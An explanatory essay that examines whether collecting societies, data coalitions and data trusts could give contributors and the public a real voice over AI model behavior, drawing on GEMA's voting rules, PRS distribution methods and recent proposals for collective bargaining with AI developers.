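# Can collective representative bodies give the public a real voice over AI model behavior?

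## What does a collecting society do, and what would a voice over model behavior require?

A collecting society licenses rights for many creators and publishers and divides the fees among them. The legal term is "collective management organization". The best-known ones work in music. A bar or radio station that plays songs usually pays a society instead of dealing with the songwriters directly. About 230 societies in 120 countries belong to CISAC, their international confederation, and together they represent more than four million creators.

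AI developers train their models on the writing, pictures, music and conversation of many people, most of whom they never asked. Some researchers and campaigners want bodies like collecting societies to bargain with developers on behalf of these contributors. Here, "contributors" means anyone whose work, data or feedback goes into a model, whether or not they hold a legal right in it. The obvious subject for bargaining is payment, but the more ambitious proposals add model behavior, meaning a model's outputs, refusals and actions.

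That ambition raises the questions of whether such a body could speak for its contributors, and whether contributors could represent the public, meaning everyone affected by a model, including people who contributed nothing to it. A society might represent its contributors very well and still have no claim to represent the public.

### One song, from mandate to payment

Suppose a song by a songwriter in Hamburg ends up on the playlist of a pub in Leeds. She starts by joining GEMA, the German music society, and signing a contract that gives it a mandate to manage her rights. Under this contract, the *Deed of Assignment*, she transfers the worldwide exploitation rights in her works to GEMA as trustee, for all current and future types of use. She can apply to withdraw individual rights or territories, but the transfer of the rest is complete, so she needs to buy a GEMA licence even to put on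 a concert of only her own songs. GEMA then pays the money back to her as royalties, minus its costs.

GEMA has agreements with collecting societies in other countries. The British one, PRS for Music, licenses her song together with those of its own members. The pub in Yorkshire buys a blanket licence, which covers everything PRS represents for one price. Because societies around the world have signed such agreements with each other, the licence covers nearly all the music anyone is likely to play, and the landlord doesn't need to know that one of his songs came from Hamburg.

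PRS for Music now has the pub's money but no list of what the pub played. It prefers to count every performance or, where it cannot, to take a representative sample, but it considers both too expensive for background music in pubs. The *PRS Distribution Policy Guide* describes the substitute, which the society calls analogy. Market researchers visit licensed premises and note the songs they hear. PRS for Music uses these notes only to choose the mix of broadcast stations whose logs come closest to pub music. It then pays out the pub money according to what those stations played. So the songwriter earns money from British pubs only if the chosen stations play the Hamburg song, whether the landlord in Leeds plays it every night or no pub plays it at all.

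A society converts these counts into payments using a distribution key, the rules and weights by which it divides its income. PRS for Music deducts its costs, then divides what remains in the pub pool by the number of performances in the broadcast data. To use invented figures, if £2 million remained and the data showed 4 million performances, each performance would earn 50 pence and a song with 600 performances would earn £300. At least half of that goes to the writers' side and the rest to a publisher, if there is one. PRS for Music sends the writer's share to GEMA, which pays the songwriter, typically many months after people in Leeds heard the song. If she were a British member of PRS for Music, in most quarters she would have to wait until her balance reached £30 to be paid.

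An ordinary collecting society replaces its members' right to refuse uses of their work with a right to be paid for them. By GEMA's account, members assign it their rights, and it licenses them and pays out the income after deducting administration costs and a contribution to social and cultural purposes. Members can vote on changes to the distribution plan, but they have mostly given up their say over who uses their work. *Collecting societies*, a German guide for the performing arts, describes a stage director who wants to use a GEMA member's composition as background music. GEMA must license it to him on reasonable terms, so the composer no longer decides whether he can use it.

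Some collecting societies offer control over how a work is used, which matters to anyone who hopes to bargain over conduct as well as money. PRS for Music has a procedure for declining to license a member's work for particular uses, such as putting an existing song into a play or a compilation show. France's SACD, which grew out of a bureau the playwright Beaumarchais set up in 1777, negotiates general terms with theatres but leaves each author free to permit or forbid a production. Collective bargaining can therefore coexist with an individual veto, at least in the theatre, where productions are few enough for an author to consider each one.

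### Why one society and not several

The standard origin story of collecting societies begins with an unpaid café bill. In *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), a handbook from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Mihály Ficsor writes that two composers and a writer sat down in the Ambassadeurs on the Champs-Élysées in 1847 and refused to pay for their seats and meals while the orchestra played their works for free. In *Access and Reward in the Information Society*, the legal scholar Martin Kretschmer describes only one of them, Ernest Bourget, refusing to pay for a glass of sugared water. In both versions the court sided with the authors, but they could hardly use the right they had won. Cafés in Marseille, Lyon and Lille were presumably playing their songs too, and no songwriter could collect from them all. Within a few years they had a society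 to do it, the forerunner of today's SACEM.

Economists call this a problem of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing a price and checking that they keep to it. A collecting society reduces these costs but does not eliminate them. Kretschmer reports that in 1999 the British society took in about £75.5 million from places like pubs, clubs and shops, and spent 24.5 percent of it on administration. For broadcasters, who are few and easy to find, the figure was 14.6 percent. Administration costs this much even when one organization does the work for everybody. A songwriter acting alone would spend more on finding the pub in Leeds than it could ever owe her.

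The same arithmetic favours a single society in each field. Ficsor argues that performing rights in music are a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Two societies would need two offices, two staffs and two monitoring networks, and every pub would need two licences. A landlord trying to avoid paying could also tell each society that he played only the other's songs.

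European judges have largely accepted this. A French discothèque operator complained that SACEM charged him 8.25 percent of turnover for its whole repertoire when his venues mostly played British and American records. In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that SACEM could refuse to license only part of its repertoire if splitting it would raise the costs of managing contracts and monitoring use. In 2014 the same court let stand a Czech law that allowed only one society to operate in the field.

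Ficsor once ran the Hungarian music society, so he is not a neutral source on the benefits of monopoly. Kretschmer cites work by the legal scholar Ariel Katz that disputes the natural-monopoly analysis. The economists Handle and Watt (2025), in *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century*, take a middle position. They see little evidence that digital technology has made collecting societies obsolete, though they say systematic empirical research is scarce. They compare the societies' bargaining to that of trade unions, and think the societies should be judged against real alternatives, such as direct deals or commercial middlemen, rather than an imaginary perfect market.

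Kretschmer points out that when a collecting society has a monopoly, no market price can form for the licences it sells to pubs or the service it provides to songwriters. Governments supervise the societies instead. European societies generally cannot refuse to license, must admit anyone who meets a threshold, and must account publicly for their finances.

Only part of the case for collective licensing carries over to AI. There are few major AI developers and they are easy to find, so in that respect they resemble early broadcasters rather than cafés. Ficsor notes that when radio began, authors saw no great need for a society because they could monitor the handful of stations themselves, while broadcasters needed quick access to a large stock of music. With AI, the expense comes from the number of contributors, each of whom has a tiny share. Usage reports, already unreliable for pubs, may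 not exist at all for AI. Handle and Watt observe that generative AI services seldom attribute the creators whose works went into them.

### Where model behavior gets decided

A developer shapes a model's behavior at several points, and a representative body would need influence over at least one of them to affect that behavior.

AI companies first shape a model's behavior when they choose its training data. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, lists this choice among their main tools for doing so, since different data may produce different outputs. Written rules come next. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for its model Claude, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The current constitution is 79 pages long. According to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the much shorter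 2023 version drew its principles from sources as different as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service.

Fine-tuning is further training, after a model has learned from a large body of text, that pushes it toward some kinds of answer. One common method is to have people compare answers and train the model toward the ones they prefer. An AI can also judge the answers. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and can train later versions on the results. The outcome depends heavily on the instructions human raters follow or, when an AI is the judge, on who wrote the constitution.

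The instructions a model receives in use come last. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, and then the user types a request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks these in a "chain of command". Some rules are fixed, such as the one against helping users make a bomb, while others are defaults that people can change. For example, a user can generally have the model insult him for fun.

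The developer now has the final say at each of these points. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad internal group approves it. OpenAI also collects public feedback and says it has made many changes in response. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its constitution. Neither arrangement gives outsiders a vote. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the rules around five values but kept the same division of labor. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, while businesses and users direct the work within those boundaries.

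A body that won a new rule in the Spec would have a statement of OpenAI's intent, but the models might not reliably follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation.

Contributors who hold copyright may have some control over whether their works go into the training data, but copyright gives them no direct control over the rules, the ratings or the instructions in use. To influence those, a society would have to offer its members' works in exchange for changes to how the model behaves.

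### Contributors, users and the public

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to get a tenant out before winter. The landlord is a user. Housing lawyers are contributors, because the model relies partly on explanations of eviction law they have posted online. The tenant has never published anything, used a chatbot or rated its answers, so he is only a member of the public. Yet he has the most at stake, because the model might explain the notice period and mention that tenants can contest an eviction, or it might draft a letter designed to frighten him into leaving early.

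Contributors are not a rough sample of everybody, even though most people belong to more than one of these groups. In the bricklayer's case, the lawyers would naturally demand payment, credit and perhaps the right to withdraw their articles. If they win that right and use it, the model may have less information about tenants' defences, leaving the bricklayer worse off because the contributors' representatives did their job. The lawyers may well care about tenants, but their society has no mandate to represent them, just as nobody expects GEMA to bargain for listeners.

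### Four tests of a real voice

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several things people mean when they say that one person represents another. The representative may have received authority from the people she represents, answer to them afterwards, resemble them, or act in their interest and respond to what they want. A representative can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. GEMA has the songwriter's signature, which gives it very strong authority, at least over her rights. A group drawn by lot might resemble the bricklayer's town quite closely, although nobody in the town chose it. A lawyers' society that bargained over eviction advice would have no authority from the bricklayer and little resemblance to him, and he would have to hope that it acted in his interest.

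Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when an organization serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people most likely to complain are gone. The songwriter can formally leave GEMA, but because it is a natural monopoly, she may have nowhere comparable to go. The landlord can switch to another chatbot the same day. The bricklayer could only have voice, because he was never a customer and no choice of his protects him from the letter.

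A real voice over model behavior, then, has to pass four tests.

*Inclusion* means that the people affected by the behavior in question can take part in decisions about it. The bricklayer needs a vote, an equal chance of selection, or a representative who answers to people in his position, though not everyone on earth has to vote on every rule. A body open only to rightholders fails this test for the public, however well it treats its members.

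The people represented must be able to choose and remove their representatives. Membership alone is not enough, since members may have no vote, or votes of very unequal weight. An advisory board appointed by the developer does not meet this requirement either.

A voice over model behavior requires *effect*, meaning that the body's decisions change what the developer does from what it would have done anyway. What it would have done is often hard to establish, because a company can consult people on a change it had already planned and then credit them with it. A binding agreement is the strongest evidence of effect, and a documented reversal also counts, but an invitation to comment does not.

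*Checking* means that someone outside the developer can find out whether a promised change happened. The songwriter can read the rules PRS for Music uses to pay her, but she cannot hear what the pub in Leeds played. By contrast, anyone with an account can ask a model the landlord's question before and after a change and compare the answers, and OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for measuring its models against the Spec. But outsiders mostly cannot see the training data, the instructions to the raters, or the instructions a letting agency gives its own version of the chatbot, which may answer the same question differently.

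## Who proposes such bodies for AI, and what is the case for them?

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the fullest case for collective bargaining with AI developers. Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li are university researchers, and Matt Prewitt is president of the RadicalxChange Foundation, an American non-profit that campaigns for shared control of data. They want people who produce information to pool it and let representatives negotiate with developers over its use. A body that holds or controls a group's data and bargains on the group's behalf is called a data intermediary. Its members might be journalists, researchers or artists, or people whose chats with an AI leave records that developers can train on.

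### Why information is hard to sell

The argument starts with how competition sets prices. Sellers undercut one another until the price falls to roughly the cost of making one more unit. Another copy of a newspaper article costs almost nothing to make, so competition pushes its price toward zero, however much the first copy cost. Suppose an investigation into rogue landlords costs a newspaper £30,000 and is worth £1 to each of 100,000 readers. Society would gain £70,000 overall. But if rivals can copy the article the same morning and sell it for a penny, the newspaper won't recover its £30,000, and it won't fund the next investigation.

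Producers of information have therefore always needed some protection from competition. Vincent and colleagues list copyright and patents, secrecy, government funding and the market power of large firms. Producers also had protection that nobody designed, because extracting anything useful from a mass of text or figures was slow, and this held back people who wanted to profit from what others had published.

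AI removes much of this protection. Copyright covers the wording of the landlord investigation but not the facts in it, and a model can extract and restate those facts. This makes the information more useful but reduces the newspaper's share of its value. Vincent and colleagues expect producers to respond by creating less information or hiding more of it. Volunteers who contribute to free software and open science may also stop if they conclude that their work mainly enriches companies.

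When anyone can analyse the public record, those with enough money to act on the results have the advantage. A housing lawyer's free article about eviction helps a tenant who reads it, but a developer with data centres can turn thousands of such articles into a product. Vincent and colleagues argue that public information empowers each actor in proportion to their ability to exploit it, which probably depends on capital. Publishing more may therefore concentrate power instead of spreading it. At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which investors discover that the surest returns come from pooling their money and handing the decisions to a few people or AI agents.

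That last step is the most speculative. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not settled whether bigger pools of capital earn better returns, and they support their claim that AI will favour size with reasoning rather than measurements. But the case for bargaining does not depend on this step, because the newspaper would need to recover its £30,000 even if dozens of developers were competing.

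Producers have to bargain together because a single contribution hardly matters. If fifty housing lawyers have explained the same notice period, an AI developer can do without any one of them, and the first to sell makes the other forty-nine explanations nearly worthless. *Labor as Capital*, an unfinished draft by Cullen, Li and Li (2025), models a similar problem among workers whose expertise trains an employer's AI. When each worker in the model owned her data, she no longer had a reason to hide what she knew, but her data strengthened the firm's bargaining position against her colleagues, and all of them could end up worse off. Collective ownership gave the best outcome, but the workers preferred individual ownership, which may make it hard to recruit them to a collective body.

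### What the representatives would ask for

Vincent and colleagues argue that without collective bargaining, information ends up either under one owner's private control or out in public. Representatives could instead hold it for a large group and release it cautiously to developers on agreed terms, which would include payment, limits on how developers may later use the data, and duties to report.

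The preprint gives no sample clause about model behavior, but one is easy to imagine. An intermediary representing housing lawyers might license its members' articles on two conditions: the model must mention the right to contest an eviction whenever a landlord asks it for an eviction notice, and the developer must publish yearly figures on how often it does so. Vincent and colleagues also want intermediaries to use unpublished information to test models. The lawyers could write a few hundred eviction problems, keep them secret and test each new version on them. Outsiders could then check the developer's promises without relying on the developer's own tests.

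An ordinary collecting society generally cannot refuse a licence, but a body that wants to set conditions on how a model behaves must be able to refuse one. Vincent and colleagues therefore urge producers to stop developers from training on their work without negotiating. They also ask regulators for an exemption from competition law, which may forbid producers to act together in this way. A draft on the Authors Guild's *Collective Bargaining* page would give such an exemption to freelance writers, artists and songwriters.

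### Who would choose the representatives

In the June 2025 preprint, Vincent and colleagues call the representatives "trusted" and expect them to care about things beyond money and power, such as the well-being of the people they represent. The preprint includes no procedure for choosing representatives, removing them or checking their work. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action could produce "labor cartel" conditions, which would also be unhealthy for markets.

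The preprint's abstract covers producers of information in general, but in the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Vincent and colleagues focus on small and medium-sized producers. They write that these producers need to be able to "appoint representatives". That would give producers some choice, but they don't specify in the abstract whether producers would have equal votes or could dismiss a negotiator who sold their work too cheaply. In a web summary of the final paper, they allow an intermediary to be a cooperative, a non-profit, a company or a public body. Contributors' rights would differ greatly between these, since members of a cooperative typically elect its board, while a company's directors answer to its shareholders.

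Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, would require representatives to advocate for their members as fiduciaries, roughly as a lawyer must for a client. But he also wants them to act like unions, which sometimes override what individual members prefer. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining*, a summary of its current projects with choirs and news organizations, adds a right for every individual to opt out. This right lets members leave, which Hirschman calls exit, but does not let them replace the negotiator. *Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, offers a more democratic design that defines data unions as elected organizations.

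### Mediators of individual data

Proposals to pay people for their data predate ChatGPT. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for such payments in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, he and the economist Glen Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", organizations that would negotiate royalties or wages for the people whose data technology companies use. Vincent and colleagues cite the article in describing their own idea of a data intermediary.

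In 2020, RadicalxChange turned the idea into a legislative proposal, *The Data Freedom Act*, under which "data coalitions" would bargain over terms and conditions as well as payment. A few projects were already heading in this direction. According to RadicalxChange's *Solving the Social Dilemma*, the Data Dividend Project aimed to enforce property rights in data under California's privacy law, and Ocean Protocol was building marketplaces where people could trade data.

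Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, report that data coalitions struggled to gain momentum without supporting legislation. They also distrust markets in which each person sells her own data, because a deal affects people who took no part in it. For example, a woman who sends a DNA sample to a testing company learns about her ancestry, but her relatives may have wanted to keep theirs private. Medical researchers might use the sample to find treatments, and insurers might use it to discriminate against people with similar genes. Whether the deal is good or bad overall can change as more of the people it affects are counted.

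This is a good argument against leaving decisions about data to individuals, but it also counts against letting contributors represent the public, because the relatives and the patients may not belong to the woman's coalition either. Henderson and Prewitt accept that coalitions would impose burdens on one another, and conclude that an overarching regulatory framework is necessary.

### Data trusts

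Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed using an older legal form, the trust, in which one person holds rights for the benefit of others and must manage them loyally. People would pool their data protection rights, and a trustee would use those rights to negotiate with the companies that collect their data. If a company used the data in a way the trust opposed, the trustee could demand that the company erase the data.

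Delacroix and Lawrence compare data trusts with the land societies of nineteenth-century Britain. Only people with enough property could vote, so the societies helped members without much money acquire freehold land and, with it, the vote. A data trust would likewise combine rights that are of little use to one person acting alone.

Trust law holds trustees to strict rules. If beneficiaries take a trustee to court, she has to prove that she acted properly. She may receive a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with theirs. For this reason, Delacroix and Lawrence reject a rival proposal to make data companies the fiduciaries of their users. A company that owes its shareholders a profit from the data has the same kind of conflict of interest as a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

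Trusts give beneficiaries less certain voting rights. Some might consult members constantly and work much like cooperatives, while others might not. Unlike the songwriter in GEMA, members would choose between trusts with different aims, such as medical research or financial return, and switch when their views changed. But if switching is easy, each trust may stay small, and a developer could ignore it.

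In 2019, European law let people access, move and sometimes erase their data, but did not yet let them hand those rights to a trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence thought this would require new legislation.

Meanwhile, others were using the term "data trust" for something different. In 2018 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, began to assess data trusts with the UK government. According to Out-Law, its three pilots covered wildlife recordings, food waste, and city data such as energy use and parking. They aimed to make data more accessible, not to help contributors bargain. Delacroix and Lawrence complained that frameworks for sharing data between organizations had little in common with legal trusts.

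Pilots closer to their idea came later, through the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge. Gardner (2022) announced the first two, one for residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and the other for a study of pregnancy and childhood in Scotland. The Scottish trust was still building its infrastructure in January 2023, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* A third pilot dealt with medical records. The British government had planned to open the family doctors' records of 55 million people to planners and researchers, but postponed the scheme after critics objected that patients had no meaningful say. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* explored why people opted out and whether they would find a trust more acceptable.

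*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), by the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, drew on a survey of 45 people who ran data trusts and similar projects or worked on related topics. The respondents were generally optimistic. Existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions, but doing all of them, including collective negotiation under independent trustees, was still difficult.

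### A public trust over training data

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national public trust for AI training data. A country with many AI developers, such as the US or the UK, would set up the trust to scrape the internet and collect people's ratings of models' answers. Commercial developers would license this data for a share of their revenue. They would have to use only the trust's data, and the trust would verify that they did.

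This resembles a blanket licence for the whole internet, but it divides the money differently. The royalties could go into public funds, which might, for example, give grants to artists, so the trust would not need to calculate how much each contributor's work had influenced a model. Chan and colleagues point to Canada, where artists receive money from a levy on cassettes and CDs.

The trust could also influence model behavior in several ways. It could require audits to check that a model's answers were good enough and that its filters caught poor content. It could make developers limit how quickly customers use a model, so that nobody could flood the web with machine-written junk. It would also control some of the human ratings that developers use in fine-tuning.

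The trustees would act for the whole public, including people who had never written anything online. Chan and colleagues want the board to reflect a wide range of perspectives and report regularly to the legislature, but they leave the rest of its governance for later. The bricklayer who faces eviction would therefore have a representative in principle, but no stated way to choose or remove that representative. If the trust belonged to a country other than his, he might have no representative.

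Chan and colleagues recognize that the plan would take considerable political will, and they discuss the danger that developers will need less human data as models generate more of their own. Anthropic already has Claude write and rank practice answers, and a trust that controlled human ratings could not withhold those. Not everyone who favoured collective control wanted the state to hold the data. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy*, which Prewitt signed, criticizes proposals that default to "state stewardship". In 2025 Vincent and colleagues still saw state-supported data trusts as possible partners in a future coalition, and Prewitt found few major, successful precedents for trusted data intermediaries of any kind.

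The table sets out what each body would seek, and for whom.

| Proposal | Payment | Control over uses | Whom it would represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediators of individual data (2018) | Main aim | Secondary | People who supply data |
| Data trusts (2019) | Depends on the trust | Main aim | People who join |
| Data coalitions (2020) | Yes | Yes | Members, as one layer of the public |
| Public data trust (2023) | Yes, into public funds | Yes, through audits and access rules | The national public |
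| Collective bargaining for information (2025) | Yes | Yes, through limits and reporting duties | Producers of information |

### Regulation or open models instead

A legislature could require chatbots to treat tenants fairly, but Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies have the political influence to resist regulation, that regulation responds slowly and leaves gaps, and that governments struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that rules alone would give people enough reason to keep producing local information. Prewitt adds that a country without a leading AI model may have little power over the owners of one, and that if a country does control such a model, its government may stop answering to its citizens.

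Political influence is a problem for bargaining as well. Intermediaries need an exemption from competition law and a clear legal form, and a company that can block a safety law can probably block those too. Henderson and Prewitt admit that the laws their coalitions need would threaten powerful interests. Both approaches also have trouble working across borders. Music societies license internationally, but they rely on copyright laws in each country.

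The reply about incentives is more convincing, because a ban on frightening eviction letters does not fund the next investigation into landlords, though a tax could, as the Canadian levy shows. Bargaining may be faster, since lawyers could revise a yearly licence sooner than a parliament could amend a statute.

Law and bargaining often work together. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives the example of Spain's Riders Law, which entitles workers' representatives to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. A union can use this information to learn what there is to bargain about, and it has more expertise and strength to act on it than a single delivery rider. Delacroix and Lawrence see data trusts as a complement to regulation, and Prewitt wants governments to make intermediaries easier to set up. Still, legislation can reach further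 than bargaining. A law on eviction letters could bind a developer that had never used the lawyers' articles, and the bricklayer can vote for the legislators who pass it.

Other people would spread power by releasing open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Vincent and colleagues answer that this may not work if the best private models stay ahead, or if profiting from an open model still takes a lot of capital. Private models could lose their lead with any new release, so that lead is a weak reason to build permanent institutions. The need for capital is likely to last longer, because even a free model needs computers to run on and a business needs customers.

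Prewitt wants open models and data intermediaries to develop together. He concedes that specialized data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models, but thinks a group could combine it with an open model to compete in its own field. In one of his thought experiments, a medium-sized country pools all the medical data from its public hospitals, trains a leading medical AI and sells it abroad for its citizens' benefit. In *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit together*, a post in his newsletter *Data Leverage*, Vincent also sees a role for publicly accessible and accountable models. Either approach could give people influence over a model of their own, but the landlord could keep using a private chatbot that they don't control.

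Open models would also make conditions on behavior harder to enforce. Even if the housing lawyers persuaded a developer to have its open model mention tenants' defences, a letting agency could download the model and train it to leave them out.

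## Who gets a vote inside a collecting society?

Most of the proposals for bargaining with AI developers don't specify how contributors would choose their representatives. Collecting societies have had to settle this. At GEMA, about one member in twenty has a vote in the general assembly, the yearly meeting that elects the board and changes the rules.

According to GEMA's *Annual Report with Transparency Report 2024*, the society had 98,105 members at the end of 2024. Of these, 4,918 were full members, who can vote in the assembly, and 93,187 were associates, who can only elect delegates to it. Total membership had grown to 103,094 by the end of 2025, and GEMA gives the number of associates as more than 95,000 in a leaflet about the two grades.

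Only full members are members in the legal sense. An associate is someone who has signed the contract and assigned her rights to GEMA. GEMA pays her the same royalties as a full member for the same use of her music, so the songwriter from Hamburg would earn no less from the pub in Leeds as an associate. But she gives up as much control over her songs as a full member does and gets far less control over GEMA in return.

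### How a songwriter earns a vote

GEMA's statutes (GEMA, 2024) set the conditions. A composer must first spend five years as an associate and must also earn at least €30,000 from GEMA over five consecutive years, including at least €1,800 a year in four consecutive years. A publisher needs €75,000. In May 2026 the assembly amended the clauses on minimum income and delegates as part of a funding reform (GEMA, 2026).

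Suppose the songwriter earns €5,000 a year from GEMA. She would earn €25,000 over any five years, so she could stay an associate for her whole career. A colleague who earns €50,000 from one advertising jingle and almost nothing afterwards would also fail to qualify, because she lacks the four steady years.

GEMA's managers may also make a full member an associate again, with the supervisory board's agreement, if her payments average less than €1,200 a year over three years or less than €1,000 over six. They cannot do this once she has been a full member for ten years. A composer who stopped writing decades ago may therefore still vote, while the songwriter with her steady €5,000 may not. The rule favours members who once earned a lot, and past earnings only roughly reflect how much a member has at stake now.

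The supervisory board can also admit composers, lyricists and publishers as full members for cultural reasons, even if they don't meet the income test. In each profession, it can admit as many people this way as have qualified normally. This could help a respected composer whose music earns little, but it also means the board could, in principle, choose up to half of the people who elect it.

### What the associates' delegates can do

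German law requires collecting societies to let rightholders who are not legally members elect delegates. At GEMA, these rightholders, called associates, elect up to 64 delegates every three years: 32 composers, 12 lyricists and 20 publishers. To stand, a candidate needs two years with GEMA and total earnings of at least €50 over the previous two calendar years.

The delegates can vote on everything that comes before the assembly, including the election of the supervisory board, and any ten of them can put a motion on the agenda. They cannot stand for the board or send someone else to vote in their place.

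The delegates' main weakness is that there are so few of them. If every full member and every delegate had voted in 2024, the delegates would have cast 64 of 4,982 votes, or 1.3 percent, on behalf of 95 percent of the membership. Each would have represented about 1,450 associates. Their share rises when fewer full members vote: if only 600 did, the delegates would have almost 10 percent of the votes, enough to decide a close contest.

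Voting is also harder for associates. A full member can take part online or instruct a proxy. When associates elect their delegates, the statutes don't provide for online voting, and only publishers and severely disabled members who cannot travel may send someone to vote for them. In 2026 the associates met in Berlin on 5 May, according to GEMA's invitation to the assembly, *Einladung Mitgliederversammlung 2026* (2026). So the songwriter would have had to travel from Hamburg on a Tuesday to take part, while full members could vote from home later that week.

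Delegates who represent associate members lose their seats when they succeed enough in the music business to become full members. Before the 2026 assembly, GEMA (2026) announced a by-election for three publishers' seats because their holders had become full members. The rule is reasonable, since a full member is no longer in the associates' position, but it means that associates regularly lose some of their most successful representatives.

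### Fifteen seats on the board

GEMA's supervisory board appoints and dismisses the society's managers and decides on tariffs and framework agreements with groups of users. A price for AI training, and any condition on how the resulting model behaves, would therefore probably go to the board rather than the assembly. Even a full member would influence such a deal mainly through the people she elects.

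The board has 15 members. Composers, lyricists and publishers each elect their own representatives, and the statutes fix the number of seats for each profession. The table compares those seats with the number of full members in each profession at the end of 2024. Heirs of composers and lyricists are counted under the profession of the person they inherited from.

| Profession | Full members | Share of full members | Board seats | Full members per seat |
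|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composers | 3,727 | 76% | 6 | 621 |
| Publishers | 608 | 12% | 5 | 122 |
| Lyricists | 583 | 12% | 4 | 146 |

Publishers make up an eighth of the full members but hold a third of the board seats. By this measure, a publisher's vote for the board is worth about five times a composer's. But lyricists benefit almost as much, so the arrangement doesn't simply favour companies over artists. If all full members voted together, the composers could fill every seat. GEMA also limits the largest companies. A corporate group can cast at most 20 votes in the assembly, however many publishing firms it owns, and only one of its people can sit on the board.

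Publishers cannot outvote the ten writers on the board, but each profession can veto changes to the basic rules. To change the statutes, the members' contract or the distribution plan, GEMA needs a two-thirds majority among composers, among lyricists and among publishers. If everyone voted, about 200 lyricists, or 0.2 percent of GEMA's membership, could block a new distribution plan that every composer and publisher wanted. The veto protects small professions from large ones, but it also makes existing rules harder to change, including the rules about who can vote.

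GEMA also restricts its customers' influence. Someone who regularly takes licences from GEMA, or has close ties to a firm that does, normally cannot join the board. The statutes exempt one publisher and a deputy, but neither may vote on tariffs. A body that bargained with AI developers would need a similar rule, because some publishers may also build models or own shares in the companies that do.

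### How other societies count votes

Under a 2014 EU directive on collective rights management, every member of a collecting society has the right to attend and vote at its general assembly. National governments may let societies restrict this right based on how long someone has been a member, how much money they have received or are due, or both, as long as the criteria are fair and proportionate. GEMA's requirements of five years and €30,000 match these two criteria, but GEMA uses them to decide who counts as a member.

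Like GEMA, some other collecting societies have two-tier membership. VG Musikedition, a much smaller German society that licenses sheet music, had 2,219 affiliated and full members in total at the end of 2025, according to its *Transparenzbericht 2025*.

Austria's AKM gives delegates less power than GEMA does. According to AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026), people who receive royalties without being full members can vote through delegates only on some matters, such as the terms of the contracts under which AKM manages their rights. An ordinary decision requires a tenth of the full members to be present or represented and more than half of the valid votes to be in favour, so just over a twentieth of the full members can be enough to pass a motion.

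GVL, which collects money for German performers and for producers of recordings, lets far more people vote. In June 2025 it invited around 180,000 artists and producers to elect 22 delegates online over four days (GVL, 2025). An actor or session musician could take part without reaching an income threshold or travelling to Berlin. But each delegate represents more than 8,000 people, and the delegates do not control GVL by themselves. GVL is a company owned by four associations: a union of orchestra musicians, an actors' association and two groups of music businesses. The delegates and owners meet as one body, which approved the 2025 accounts in June 2026 (GVL, 2026). The owners also have a separate assembly (GVL, *Transparency Report 2025*, 2026).

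France's SACEM uses a third method, giving some members more votes than others. An ordinary member has one vote, while members in the higher grades, which they reach largely by earning enough royalties, have 16. Unlike GEMA's assembly, this system includes everyone, but it still gives successful writers much more weight. It is probably the easiest system to defend to a songwriter who complains that she has no say, because she has a vote, though it is harder to tell how much that vote is worth.

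### Ten percent of the votes and almost none of the power

A hypothetical society licenses legal writing to AI developers and gives its members votes in proportion to their royalties. A legal publisher has 40 votes, a newspaper has 35, a law firm has 15, and ten housing lawyers have one each. A motion passes with 51 of the 100 votes.

The ten lawyers hold 10 percent of the votes, so they might expect about a tenth of the influence. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, offered a way to test this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). For each member, one counts how many of the possible combinations of the others' votes would let that member's vote decide the result. Dividing this count by the total for all members gives the member's share of the power, which we now call the Banzhaf index.

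A housing lawyer's vote is decisive only when the other twelve members have cast exactly 50 votes in favour, so that hers makes 51. The publisher and the newspaper together have 75 votes, and the publisher and the law firm have 55, so neither pair needs her. If the publisher has only the other nine lawyers on its side, it has 49 votes and would lose even with hers. The newspaper and the law firm have exactly 50 between them. She therefore decides the result in only one of the 4,096 (2¹²) possible combinations of the others' votes, the one in which the newspaper and the law firm vote yes while the publisher and the other nine lawyers vote no.

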